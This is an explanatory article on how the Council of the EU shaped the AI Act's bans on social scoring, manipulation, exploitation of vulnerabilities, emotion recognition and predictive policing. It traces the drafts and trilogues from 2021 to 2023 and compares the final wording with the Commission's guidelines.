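# The Council of the EU and the AI Act's bans other than remote biometric identification

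## How the Council negotiated the list of banned AI practices

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It applies directly in every member state. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the first draft on 21 April 2021. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council of the European Union, where national ministers and officials negotiate, then had to agree on a common text.

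The Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk, which the European Commission describes on its page *AI Act*. Article 5 of the Act bans the practices at the highest level. One level down are high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores exams. A company may sell a high-risk system, and an employer or school may use it, if they meet requirements such as risk management and human oversight. A ban normally covers placing a system on the EU market, putting it into service (supplying it for its first use) and using it.

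The legal scholar Patricia García Majado observes in *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* that a system that is not banned under Article 5 often falls into the high-risk category. This gave the negotiators a way to compromise, because a government that would not accept a ban on a practice could still accept controls on it.

The Commission proposed four bans in 2021:

- AI that uses subliminal techniques, which work below a person's conscious awareness, to distort behaviour in a harmful way
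- AI that exploits the vulnerabilities of a group due to age or disability
- social scoring by public authorities, meaning the rating of people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, with certain kinds of unfavourable treatment as the result
- police use of "real-time" remote biometric identification in public spaces, with exceptions

The Commission's press release gave the example of a toy with a voice assistant that encourages children to do something dangerous.

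### How the governments agreed among themselves

The Council starts talks with Parliament only after the member states' governments have agreed on a position. One member state holds the Council's Presidency for six months at a time. It chairs the meetings, drafts compromises and negotiates with Parliament on the Council's behalf. Portugal, Slovenia, France, Czechia, Sweden and Spain held the Presidency in turn between the Commission's proposal and the final deal.

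National officials went through the Act line by line in the Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society (WP TELECOM). They began in the spring of 2021 under Portugal's Council presidency. Slovenia took over in July and described the next months in a progress report, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). WP TELECOM met eight times between 6 July and 16 November. The Commission presented the whole text, and the delegations gave their first reactions. Interior and justice specialists had a separate workshop on 30 September, and telecoms ministers held an informal meeting only about the AI Act on 15 October.

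The Council negotiated mainly through Presidency compromise texts. The Presidency collects comments, rewrites the draft, circulates it, and collects comments again. On 5 October 2021 Slovenia asked for written suggestions on the first 29 articles, including the bans, and 18 member states replied. Slovenia used their replies and the earlier discussions to draft a partial compromise covering Articles 1 to 7 and three annexes. García Majado dates it to 29 November 2021, and Slovenia had planned to present it to WP TELECOM the next day. This draft already contained the two changes to the bans that the Council would later publicise most. It extended the ban on social scoring to private actors, and it extended the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities to cover people who are vulnerable because of their social or economic situation.

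France redrafted the rest and presented the first consolidated text, covering the entire Act, on 17 June 2022. Czechia then produced three more versions in about four months. It described the process in the cover note to the last of these, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), dated 19 October. The Czech Presidency held a policy debate on 5 July, used the results to write a second compromise text, and drew on reactions to that text to write a third, which WP TELECOM discussed on 22 and 29 September. It then asked delegations for written comments on only the points they felt most strongly about, and spoke to governments individually. The only changes to Article 5 that the Presidency reported in the fourth text concern remote biometric identification, so the Council's wording of the other three bans had apparently stopped changing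 by early autumn 2022.

Coreper, the Committee of Permanent Representatives, is made up of the member states' ambassadors to the EU. It handles files after the working party and before the ministers, and it also approves the mandates on which the Presidency negotiates. The ministers unanimously adopted the Council's position, called a general approach, on 6 December 2022, although EU law required only a qualified majority. According to the Council's press release, *Council of EU* (2022), the general approach would let the Council open talks once Parliament had a position too. Parliament adopted its position six months later.

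### Two different lists

Parliament voted on its position on 14 June 2023, with a much longer list of bans than the Council's. It had added five bans: biometric categorisation (using bodily data to sort people by sensitive traits), predictive policing, untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, emotion recognition in certain settings, and "post" remote biometric identification, which works on recorded footage.

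The Council added no bans of its own. It only proposed amendments to those the Commission had already put forward, as García Majado notes in her account of how Article 5 came about. She cites the Slovenian text of 2021, which was an early Council draft, but her claim also holds for the Council's final position. In the table that the negotiators used in 2023, the space for the Council's text is empty beside all five bans that Parliament added.

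The governments widened two of the Commission's bans but left the number at four, which is hard to explain as an oversight. The EU's data protection authorities had published a joint opinion on 18 June 2021, and the European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body, followed on 22 September. García Majado notes that both had advised or suggested further bans of the kind Parliament later adopted. Slovenia listed both opinions in its progress report to ambassadors and ministers, so the governments had access to these ideas from the first year.

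### The trilogues

Parliament, the Council and the Commission reconcile their texts in meetings called trilogues, and they held five on the AI Act. Most of what follows about these meetings comes from the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note that the Spanish Presidency sent to Coreper on 24 November 2023.

The first trilogue took place on 14 June 2023, right after Parliament's vote and in the last weeks of the Swedish Presidency. Each side set out its priorities, and the politicians gave their officials a broad mandate to start work on the entire text. Spain led the other four trilogues. On 18 July the negotiators agreed on some of the less controversial parts and most of the chapter on supporting innovation. On 2 and 3 October, in Strasbourg, Spain tried and failed to settle which systems count as high-risk. On 24 October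 the two sides agreed on the mechanism for classifying high-risk systems and explored compromises on the bans, but reached none. This is the first political-level discussion of the bans in Spain's account. Six technical meetings followed before the fifth trilogue, which opened in Brussels on 6 December.

A Presidency needs a revised mandate from Coreper before it can depart from the general approach in these meetings. Spain sought one on 14 July, 19 September and 20 October, each time shortly before a trilogue. For the last round, it split the request in two. Ambassadors were to discuss the first part, which included the bans, on 29 November, and the second part followed on 1 December. According to Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council's revised negotiating mandate*, the ambassadors gave their approval on 1 December.

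The annex to the November note is the working table of the negotiation, usually called the four-column document. It sets the Commission's, Parliament's and the Council's wording side by side, with the draft agreement in the fourth column. Spain added a fifth column for its own compromise proposals. Green rows needed only political confirmation, while red ones still needed a decision. Among the Article 5 rows, those on manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerabilities and social scoring were green, while those on real-time biometric identification and everything Parliament had added were red. Twelve days before the final trilogue, officials had practically finished with three of the Commission's four bans, but the governments still had to decide how many of Parliament's additions to accept.

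Spain told the ambassadors that it knew of "the very limited flexibilities of the Member States on this topic". It suggested accepting four of Parliament's five additions, three of them in a narrower form, and classifying as high-risk several of the uses that would then not be banned. It also described the bans as closely linked to disputes over exceptions for law enforcement and over a duty to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before using it. All of these were on the agenda of the same meeting, so negotiators could trade a concession on one for a gain on another, and the outcome on any single ban may not reflect their views of that ban alone.

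The negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023. According to European Sources Online, Parliament endorsed the text on 13 March 2024, the Council endorsed it on 21 May, and the two institutions signed it on 13 June. The Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July. Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* gives 1 August as the date it entered into force.

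The bans began to apply on 2 February 2025, a year and a half before the general start date the Act set for its other rules. The legislators explained in the preamble that the bans started early because the risks were unacceptable and because the bans could already have an effect elsewhere, for example in civil lawsuits. Two days later, the Commission published guidelines on Article 5, which are not binding, as *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, notes. Enforcement powers followed on 2 August 2025. About a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported no announced enforcement action under any of them.

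### The letters of Article 5

Each ban has a letter in the first paragraph of Article 5, and the letters changed between the negotiation and the final law. The table below matches the letters in the four-column document of November 2023 to those in the final text, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, reproduces online.

| Ban | First proposed by | Letter in the 2023 drafts | Letter in the law |
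|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Commission | (a) | (a) |
| Exploitation of vulnerabilities | Commission | (b) | (b) |
| Social scoring | Commission | (c) | (c) |
| Real-time remote biometric identification | Commission | (d) | (h) |
| Predictive policing | Parliament | (da) | (d) |
| Untargeted scraping of facial images | Parliament | (db) | (e) |
| Emotion recognition | Parliament | (dc) | (f) |
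| Biometric categorisation | Parliament | (ba) | (g) |
| "Post" remote biometric identification | Parliament | (dd) | no ban |
| Sexual images of a person without consent | added in 2026 | none | (ba) |
| Child sexual abuse material | added in 2026 | none | (bb) |

The letter (ba) is the one most likely to mislead, because in the 2023 drafts it stood for biometric categorisation, which is now point (g). In 2026 the legislators gave the letters (ba) and (bb) to new bans on AI-made sexual images, in an amending regulation that the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces. These bans have applied since 2 December 2026, as the Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The Commission counts the pair as a single practice, so its own list has nine entries rather than ten.

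Point (d) can also mislead readers, because it means biometric identification in a paper from 2023 and predictive policing in the law. Spain added to the confusion in its column of the table by labelling predictive policing (iiia) and emotion recognition (iiic), as though they were sub-items of the biometric ban.

### What the documents can show

The Slovenian report, the Czech compromise text and the Spanish note are all marked LIMITE, which the Council uses for internal papers that it does not routinely publish. The three countries were writing for other governments and could be franker than in a press release, but they also wanted something from those governments. When Spain told the ambassadors that some concession was necessary to reach a deal with Parliament, it was both reporting on the talks and asking for a mandate.

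The papers give little information about individual governments' positions, so they cannot establish whether, for example, France or Germany resisted a particular ban. Slovenia wrote of "many delegations" and "several Member States", and did not name the 18 countries that had sent comments. Spain consulted the delegations through meetings and questionnaires between 9 and 23 November 2023, then reported that it had addressed "most concerns" without saying whose they were or which ones remained.

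They are much better evidence of what the Council wanted as a body, though some columns of the table are stronger evidence than others. The Council's column contains the general approach, which all the governments adopted, although their unanimity proves only that each could accept the text. The fifth column contains what the Spanish Presidency thought it could persuade both sides to accept in late November 2023, and it became the Council's position only as far as the ambassadors agreed. The note also predates the last trilogue, so the best evidence of the bargaining between 6 and 9 December is indirect and comes from the differences between Spain's November wording and the law.

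## Social scoring, manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerabilities

Officials had settled the wording of these three bans before the final trilogue opened. In the Council of the EU's November 2023 note, Spain told the ambassadors that the compromises marked green stayed within the general approach, as amended by their later mandates, and asked them to confirm this.

The officials adopted Parliament's text on manipulation almost word for word, but mostly kept the Council's text on vulnerabilities. Parliament and the Council had wanted nearly the same thing on social scoring. The table compares the main elements of the four texts, and its last column follows the final wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 5*.

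| Element | Commission, 2021 | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social scoring: who may not do it | Public authorities and those acting for them | Public and private actors | Public and private actors | Public and private actors |
| Social scoring: who receives a score | Individuals | Individuals | Individuals or groups | Individuals or groups |
| Social scoring: characteristics used | Known or predicted | Known or predicted | Known, inferred or predicted | Known, inferred or predicted |
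| Manipulation: techniques | Subliminal | Subliminal | Subliminal, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive | Subliminal, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive |
| Vulnerabilities: grounds | Age, physical or mental disability | Age, disability, specific social or economic situation | Open list that includes personality traits | Age, disability, specific social or economic situation |
| Manipulation and vulnerabilities: link to distorted behaviour | Purpose | Objective or effect | Objective or effect | Objective or effect |
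| Manipulation and vulnerabilities: harm | Physical or psychological | Physical or psychological | Significant | Significant |
| Manipulation and vulnerabilities: probability of harm | Likely | Reasonably likely | Likely | Reasonably likely |

### Social scoring

The Commission wanted to stop public authorities, and anyone acting on their behalf, from using AI to evaluate people's "trustworthiness" over a period of time from their social behaviour or personal characteristics. A score was not enough to trigger the ban. It had to lead to at least one of two kinds of unfavourable treatment:

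- treatment in a social context unrelated to the one in which the data originated
- treatment that is unjustified, or disproportionate to the person's social behaviour or its gravity

A town that refuses a family a nursery place because of unpaid parking fines would meet the first condition. A housing office that evicts a tenant over one noise complaint could meet the second, even though the complaint and the penalty both concern housing. The two conditions underwent only stylistic changes throughout the negotiation.

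The Slovenian Presidency's compromise text of November 2021, the Council of the EU's first redraft of the article, extended the ban on social scoring to private actors and listed this first among its changes to the bans. The Commission had argued in the preamble that social scoring can lead to discrimination and exclude certain groups, and that it may violate the right to dignity and the values of equality and justice. Slovenia added a reference to private actors there but no new justification. The existing argument still applied because it didn't depend on who does the scoring. The EU's data protection authorities had made the case for the extension more directly in their joint opinion that June, which said that private companies such as social media providers also process vast amounts of personal data and can use it to score people. They also objected to the phrase "over a certain period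 of time", which stayed in every later version.

By the time of the general approach, the Council of the EU had also removed the word "trustworthiness". Had the word stayed, a company could easily have avoided the ban by arguing that its score measured something else, such as health or productivity. The summary of changes that ministers received does not mention the removal.

The Commission's preamble had described the target as scoring "for general purpose", and the Council dropped that phrase too. Slovenia had meanwhile added to the preamble that the ban should not affect lawful evaluations of people for one or more specific purposes. Banks, insurers and employers routinely evaluate people, so including private companies in the ban probably required some limit of this kind.

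Parliament also removed the restriction to public authorities and the word "trustworthiness", and made two additions that are in the law. The first covers scores given to groups, such as the residents of a street. The Council's text protected groups against unfavourable treatment, but only where the system had scored individuals. The second covers "inferred" characteristics alongside known and predicted ones. Unlike a prediction of what people will do, an inference can concern what they already are, for example when a shop concludes from purchases that a customer is pregnant. The four-column document gives Parliament's position as the origin of the agreed wording. That is fair for these two additions, but Slovenia had proposed extending the ban to private actors a year and a half before Parliament voted.

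The extension matters, for example, if a private lender uses AI to analyse several months of applicants' social media posts and refuses loans to those who score badly.

Under the Commission's text, the lender could have continued, because it is private and acts on its own behalf. The Commission had listed AI that assesses creditworthiness as high-risk, so the lender would have faced requirements instead of a ban.

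Under the Council's text, the practice is probably illegal. The posts come from people's social lives and the refusal happens in the credit market, so the first condition seems to apply. The lender would have a weak defence in arguing that it evaluates people for one specific purpose, as the preamble allows. A preamble can help a court interpret an article, but it cannot create an exception that contradicts the article, and the preamble's sentence only protects evaluations that are lawful anyway. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive bars lenders from using social networks as an external source when they check consumers' creditworthiness.

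Parliament's text and the final law lead to the same result, and both deal more clearly with a lender that infers from the posts that an applicant is impulsive, and with one that scores a circle of friends and turns them all away. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission's guidelines leave credit scoring outside the ban if it uses relevant financial data, but not if it relies on data from unrelated social contexts or leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment. The lender's best remaining argument might be that, if it looked at each profile only once, it did not evaluate anyone "over a certain period".

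### Manipulation

The Commission's ban covered AI systems that use subliminal techniques "in order to" materially distort a person's behaviour, if this causes or is likely to cause physical or psychological harm. An authority would therefore have had to prove that purpose. Few companies write down a plan to distort their customers' behaviour, and a recommendation system can learn to do it by trial and error without anyone planning it.

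From the Slovenian text onwards, the Council widened the ban to cover systems with "the objective to or the effect of" distorting behaviour. Parliament used nearly the same words. The governments added a qualification in the preamble that authorities may not presume an intention to distort behaviour if the distortion comes from factors outside the system that its provider or user could not reasonably foresee and mitigate. But the provider or user need not have intended the harm itself, and the harm can build up over time.

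The Council also narrowed the ban slightly, from harm that is "likely" to harm that is "reasonably likely". Parliament kept "likely", and so did the officials in the draft agreement of November 2023. But the final law has "reasonably likely". The wording changed after negotiators had marked this part of the text as agreed, perhaps to match the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, where the draft agreement already had "reasonably likely".

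The more serious problem was the word "subliminal", which neither the Commission nor the Council defined in the article. The usual example is an image that flashes past too quickly for the viewer to notice, but most of the online manipulation that people worry about does not work like that. The Czech Presidency tried to broaden the term in the preamble to include techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist, for example in virtual reality or through machine-brain interfaces. But the article in the general approach still required techniques "beyond a person's consciousness", so a court would have had to choose between the article and the preamble.

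Parliament dealt with the problem in the article itself by adding "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", the largest extension of the manipulation ban in the negotiation. A chatbot that poses as a lonely widow to get money out of someone uses no hidden stimulus, since the victim reads every word. The Council's wording would have been hard to apply to that case, but the law's wording covers it. Parliament also extended the ban to the manipulation of groups and to harm to groups.

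Parliament also narrowed the ban. Under its wording, which became law, the technique must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead to a decision that the person would not otherwise have made. The phrase closely follows the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law against misleading and aggressive selling. It makes the vague "materially distort" somewhat more specific, but it also gives authorities more to prove. The word "purposefully" brings back some of the difficulty that the Council had removed with "objective or effect", because a system can learn to deceive people even if nobody designed it to.

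The final wording on harm is broader than the Council's in one respect and probably narrower in another. The Commission and the Council both required physical or psychological harm. The governments explained in their preamble that EU consumer law already prohibits unfair commercial practices that cause financial harm to consumers, with or without AI. Parliament replaced "physical or psychological harm" with "significant harm". In the final preamble, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, the legislators explained that this includes sufficiently important damage to physical or psychological health or to financial interests. The ban can therefore cover a system that manipulates people into gambling away their savings, even if the only harm is financial. It probably does not cover a system that makes them mildly anxious, though the Council's text might have.

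Parliament also wanted an exemption allowing AI systems to use subliminal techniques for approved therapeutic purposes if the people exposed to them, or their legal guardians, gave specific informed consent. In the draft agreement of November 2023, the space for this exemption is empty and the row is green, so the officials had agreed to leave it out.

The Council's preamble already contained an alternative, which said that the bans on manipulation and exploitation should not affect lawful medical treatment that follows the applicable standards, such as psychological treatment of a mental disease or physical rehabilitation. This covers more techniques than Parliament's exemption and does not mention consent, but a preamble can only guide interpretation. The legislators dropped Parliament's exemption and used the Council's version in the final preamble. They partly kept Parliament's condition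 by adding explicit consent as an example of what the law and medical standards may require.

### Exploitation of vulnerabilities

The Commission's second ban covered AI systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of a specific group due to age or physical or mental disability. The Council added vulnerabilities due to people's social or economic situation. For example, an app might find people who have just missed a rent payment and push ruinous loans on them. The Commission's text would not have protected them, whatever the harm, because it did not cover vulnerability due to poverty.

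Slovenia's first version referred to any "social or economic situation", which everyone has. The general approach narrowed this to "a specific social or economic situation". In the preamble, the governments described this as a situation likely to make people more vulnerable to exploitation, such as extreme poverty or membership of an ethnic or religious minority. They also replaced "physical or mental disability" with "disability" as the EU's 2019 accessibility directive defines it, which includes long-term intellectual and sensory impairments. The changes from purpose to "objective or effect" and from "likely" to "reasonably likely" also apply here.

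Parliament wanted to go further, with a text that covered the vulnerabilities of a single person as well as a group, "including" known or predicted personality traits, social or economic situation, age, and physical or mental ability. The word "including" left the list open. Much of online advertising depends on guessing what kind of person is looking at the screen, so Parliament's version could have applied to a large part of that business.

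The officials kept the Council's closed list and dropped the personality traits. They took the protection of individuals and the threshold of significant harm from Parliament. If a betting app identified impulsive users and sent them offers late at night, Parliament's text would have covered an impulsive adult with a good income. The final ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers that person only if the impulsiveness is part of a disability. The ban on manipulation may still apply if the app also deceives its users, but an authority would then have to prove that the app impaired the user's ability to make an informed decision, which the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities does not explicitly require.

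### How well the Council's wording held up

Three of the Council's changes to these bans are in the law: the inclusion of private actors, the test of "objective or effect", and the protection of people in a specific social or economic situation. All three widened the bans, and the data protection authorities had explicitly demanded the first. Parliament did not try to reverse any of them.

The Council handled manipulation less well. Its text would not have banned most deceptive systems unless a court accepted the preamble's broad reading of "subliminal", and it left financial harm entirely to consumer law. That second choice has some merit, because a separate ban in the AI Act gives companies two sets of rules to follow for the same conduct. But consumer law only applies between traders and consumers, so it does not always cover a fraudster's chatbot or a political campaign.

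Critics could also object to how much the governments put in the preamble, where they wrote that common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with the law should not in themselves count as harmful manipulation. This is nearly circular, since a practice that breaches Article 5 does not comply with the law. It is more a reassurance to advertisers than an exemption. The legislators kept it in the final preamble, with advertising as an explicit example.

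The sentences on commercial practices and medical treatment came late. Neither is in the second compromise text, the first that Czechia wrote, on which governments could comment until 2 September 2022, according to the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text for Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022). Both are in the fourth draft of 19 October. The Czech Presidency's cover note to that draft does not list this part of the preamble among the changes from the third, so the Presidency probably added the sentences in September. The timing suggests that some governments asked for them, but the drafts do not identify which.

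### The Commission's guidelines

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) are the main official interpretation of the three bans, though the Commission notes that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the bans authoritatively. The law firm Freshfields found the Commission's reading notably broad and advised companies to check that their systems do not fall under it. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur stresses that the outcome depends on the circumstances of each case. Because no enforcement action was announced in the first year or so, the examples in the guidelines are still the best indication of how authorities will apply the bans.

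BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI*, a news report from February 2025, gives AI-enabled dark patterns as an example of manipulation. These are interface designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make, in this case substantial financial commitments. The Council's general approach would probably not have covered this example, because users can see the design, which makes it hardly subliminal, and because the harm is financial. Its coverage depends on Parliament's changes to both the techniques and the harm. The report also mentions applications that exploit people's socioeconomic situation, which the ban covers because of the Council.

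The commentary republished by Mondaq gives two examples of banned social scoring by public bodies. In one, a welfare agency uses unrelated data to estimate the likelihood of fraud by recipients of household allowances. In the other, a labour agency decides who gets support by scoring unemployed people partly on unrelated data such as marital status, chronic illness or past addiction. The Commission's 2021 proposal could already have covered both.

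The Council's extension affects the private sector, where the guidelines draw the line in much the same place as Slovenia did. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that companies may still assess creditworthiness, rate insurance risks and detect fraud if they do so for clearly defined purposes and in accordance with EU or national law. This closely matches the sentence on lawful evaluations that Slovenia added to the preamble in November 2021. The Commission's guidelines also consider whether the data are relevant and the treatment proportionate, so a company cannot rely on a defined purpose alone.

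## Emotion recognition and predictive policing

In its general approach, the Council kept police uses of emotion recognition and predictive policing in the high-risk category, where the Commission had put them. After Parliament voted for outright bans, the governments had to decide how much to concede.

Spain first proposed its compromise of limited bans combined with high-risk rules in a Council of the EU note dated 17 October 2023, a week before the fourth trilogue. It suggested that the Council might also add safeguards, such as monitoring and oversight at EU level. The same package covered remote biometric identification and the national security exclusion. Spain offered outlines rather than draft articles and asked the ambassadors for feedback before raising the ideas with Parliament.

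Spain also wanted Parliament to give up some controls. The Commission had put crime analytics, software that searches large datasets for hidden patterns about people, on the high-risk list. The governments wanted to take it off that list, and Spain argued that it affected fundamental rights less than predictive policing did.

### Emotion recognition

Parliament wanted to ban AI systems that infer people's emotions in law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education. Spain gave the ambassadors two options for narrowing the ban.

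The first option kept all four areas but banned only specific uses from the Act's high-risk list. It left out screening groups and crowds. It also exempted authorised medical and safety uses, including detecting dangerous fatigue, and "possibly beneficial use cases". That last exemption could have made the ban ineffective, since almost any vendor could claim some benefit for its product.

The second option limited the ban to workplaces and education. Police and border authorities could continue to use emotion recognition under the high-risk rules, as the Council already wanted.

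Spain chose the second option in its Council of the EU note of 24 November. It added the first option's exception for systems intended for medical or safety reasons, but dropped the exemptions for crowds and beneficial uses. Article 5(1)(f) of the law now has almost the same wording.

The Council briefly narrowed the text further in December. Henning published the paper that the Council presented to Parliament during the final trilogue in *The Member States' Wish List*. The November text had banned both the sale and the use of these systems for work and education, but the December paper banned only their use, so companies could still have sold them legally. The final wording, in the Council of the European Union's copy of the adopted Act, covers suppliers again.

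Three examples show the effect of these choices most clearly: a camera that rates pupils' boredom, an alarm that wakes a tired lorry driver, and a police tool that checks a suspect's voice for signs of fear.

A school camera that detects boredom is illegal under the final law, as it would have been under Parliament's text. The preamble does not name boredom, but the emotions it lists are only examples. Under Spain's first option, the camera might have escaped the ban because the high-risk list for education covered areas such as admissions and exams.

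The fatigue alarm is legal. Spain had this kind of system in mind when it suggested a safety exception, but the alarm probably does not need one. The legislators explained in the preamble that emotions do not include physical states such as pain or fatigue, and gave systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots and drivers as an example. An employer who used the same camera to detect anger in drivers would need the exception.

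Police use of emotion recognition is also legal, but the Act classifies it as high-risk. Parliament wanted to ban it. In the preamble, the legislators justified the ban at work and in education by questioning the scientific basis of emotion recognition, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. They also cited the imbalance of power between employers and workers or schools and pupils. Both arguments apply at least as strongly to a suspect in a police interview. The better explanation for the difference is that the governments would not accept a ban on police use.

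But a police force is also an employer, so it apparently cannot use the tool on its own officers or on applicants.

The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly in its 2025 guidelines. According to HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, the ban also protects job applicants and employees on probation. An employer therefore cannot use AI to rate a candidate's enthusiasm from their face in a video interview. The ban concerns biometric data, which includes facial expressions, voice patterns and the way someone types, so software that only analyses the wording of an employee's emails seems to fall outside it.

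The Commission interprets the exception for medical and safety reasons narrowly. *Understanding the EU AI Act's Prohibited Practices* (2025), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, explains that the exception does not cover monitoring of general wellbeing, so an employer or school may not use emotion recognition to detect burnout or depression. Although depression is a medical condition, a broader reading would let employers keep monitoring their staff's moods as long as they called it a health programme. The preamble supports the Commission's reading, since it limits the exception to systems sold "strictly" for medical or safety reasons and gives therapeutic use as an example.

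### Predictive policing

The ban on predictive policing changed much more than the one on emotion recognition. The table compares its five versions.

| Version | What it would ban | Condition | Covers suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament, June 2023 | Assessing the risk that people or groups will offend, or predicting offences | Use of profiling, personality traits, location or past crimes | Yes |
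| Spain's outline, October 2023 | Restricting a person's rights in law enforcement | Based solely on an AI prediction of a crime | Yes, through the social scoring ban |
| Spain's draft, November 2023 | Predicting a person's criminal behaviour in a way that infringes rights | Based solely on the system's output | No |
| Council paper, December 2023 | Placing a person under criminal investigation | Based solely on an AI prediction, without reasonable suspicion and without meaningful human assessment | No |
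| Law | Assessing or predicting the risk that a person will commit a crime | Based solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics | Yes |

Parliament's version was the broadest. It covered administrative offences as well as crimes, and explicitly covered reoffending. Because it did not contain the word "solely", police could not have avoided the ban by combining a person's profile with other evidence.

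In October, Spain suggested that the social scoring ban cover a third kind of unfavourable treatment, namely police restrictions on someone's rights based solely on an AI prediction. In the main text of its note, Spain referred to predictions "without human supervision", but in a footnote with possible wording it referred to the absence of reasonable suspicion. These tests differ, because an officer can supervise a system without having any evidence against the person it flags. The social scoring ban also applies only to evaluations over a period of time, so the addition might not have covered one-off predictions.

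The November draft put predictive policing under a separate ban but did not make the ban much clearer. A prediction is always the output of the system that makes it, so it is unclear what "based solely on the output" would have excluded. An authority would also have had to show that the prediction infringed fundamental or civil rights, in which case the practice would often have been illegal already. Spain commented beside the draft that predictive policing would remain high-risk in most cases.

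The December paper was clearer but still narrow. Its ban covered only the decision to place someone under criminal investigation, so police could have used a prediction to justify extra visits to a person's home. The ban also applied only when there was neither reasonable suspicion nor a meaningful human assessment. Police could therefore have avoided it by having an officer properly review the prediction, even if the officer had no other evidence.

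Parliament's negotiators disagreed about how to respond to the Council's paper. Henning, relying on the news outlet Euractiv, writes that the liberal negotiator Dragoș Tudorache seems to have supported the Council's demands at least temporarily, while the Social Democrat Brando Benifei opposed them. They eventually agreed on counter-demands with more bans.

The final wording is closer to Parliament's version than to the Council's, because it bans the risk assessment itself, whatever the police do with the result. The Council secured the word "solely", which in the December paper described how police relied on a prediction but in the law describes the information behind the assessment. If software scores a man only on his age, address and debts, an officer's approval probably does not make the score legal.

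The Council also secured an exception for AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, provided that the assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity. The phrase "objective and verifiable facts" comes from the December paper, where it helped define reasonable suspicion. The legislators used more of the paper's wording in the final preamble, where they wrote that nobody should be judged on such a prediction without reasonable suspicion and "without human assessment thereof". A police force could cite this to argue that human review is enough, but the stricter wording of the article prevails.

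Belgium took over the Presidency in January 2024 and had to present the result to the ambassadors. In a Council of the EU note of 26 January, it called the ban "limited and targeted" and described its wording as "slightly modified" from the ambassadors' mandate. That understates the change, because the draft the ambassadors received in November covered only the use of certain predictions, while the final text also made it illegal to supply software for certain risk assessments. Belgium's summary mentioned the exception for human assessment but not the requirement that the assessment already rest on facts.

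The ban does not apply equally across the EU, because Denmark and Ireland have special arrangements under the EU treaties on justice and policing. The legislators recorded in the preamble that Denmark is not bound by this ban when its authorities process personal data for police and criminal justice work. Ireland has a similar exemption, but it depends on whether Ireland takes part in the relevant EU rules on cooperation.

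### People and places

Statewatch's *New Technology, Old Injustice* distinguishes two main types of predictive policing, one based on people and the other on places. The final ban covers only the first. Police may not use software that gives a resident a crime risk score based only on personal characteristics, but they may use software to identify streets where burglaries are likely and send patrols there.

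Parliament's text could have applied to some of these maps, because it covered predicting offences from the past criminal behaviour of groups, and crime maps often rely on records of earlier offences. It is less clear whether the text would have applied to a map that contained no information about identifiable people.

Predictions about places and predictions about people can overlap in practice. A man's risk score may rise because he lives in a district that the software has marked as dangerous. The European Commission explains in its guidelines that police are then assessing a person, so the ban can apply. If police only send more patrols to the district, the ban does not apply, even though residents may be stopped more often as a result.

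### What "solely" means

The Commission accepts that the ban does not cover an assessment if police also use information other than a person's profile and characteristics. To prevent police from adding something trivial to avoid the ban, it requires this other information to be "real, substantial and meaningful".

In one of its examples, police suspect two people of planning an armed robbery because the pair took part in dark web chats about buying weapons. Police then use AI to combine crime maps with number plate data from the suspects' vehicles. This is legal because the police had objective grounds for suspicion before they used the AI.

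In another example, a police department assesses the risk that children will commit violent or property crimes. A child can receive a higher score because a sibling or friend has one. The police register the children, carry out extra inspections and refer them to youth services. The Commission considers this likely to be illegal. Under the Council's December wording, it would have been legal as long as the police did not place the children under criminal investigation.

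The Commission is more lenient about courts. It does not apply the ban to a tool that helps a judge decide whether to detain someone before trial, even if the developers trained it on factors such as age group, income and employment status. This is hard to reconcile with the article, because the facts before the judge mainly concern the alleged crime, while the tool predicts a future one. The Commission's reading is defensible because the judge also considers other evidence, but it allows a large category of reoffending predictions that Parliament wanted to ban.

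Human review must also be meaningful. The Commission refers to a 2022 judgment on airline passenger data, in which the EU's Court of Justice required people who check automated matches to apply objective criteria. An officer who simply confirms the software's output would be unlikely to meet that standard.

The ban can also apply to bodies other than the police. A tax authority would normally break it by using dual nationality, birthplace and number of children to predict who has committed tax crimes. The ban can cover a bank that is legally required to look for money laundering, but not if the bank follows the rules on which data to use and has people check the results. It does not cover a company that profiles customers only to protect its own business, without trying to predict a specific crime. Nor does it cover predictions of administrative offences, which Parliament had included.

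### Facial images and biometric categories

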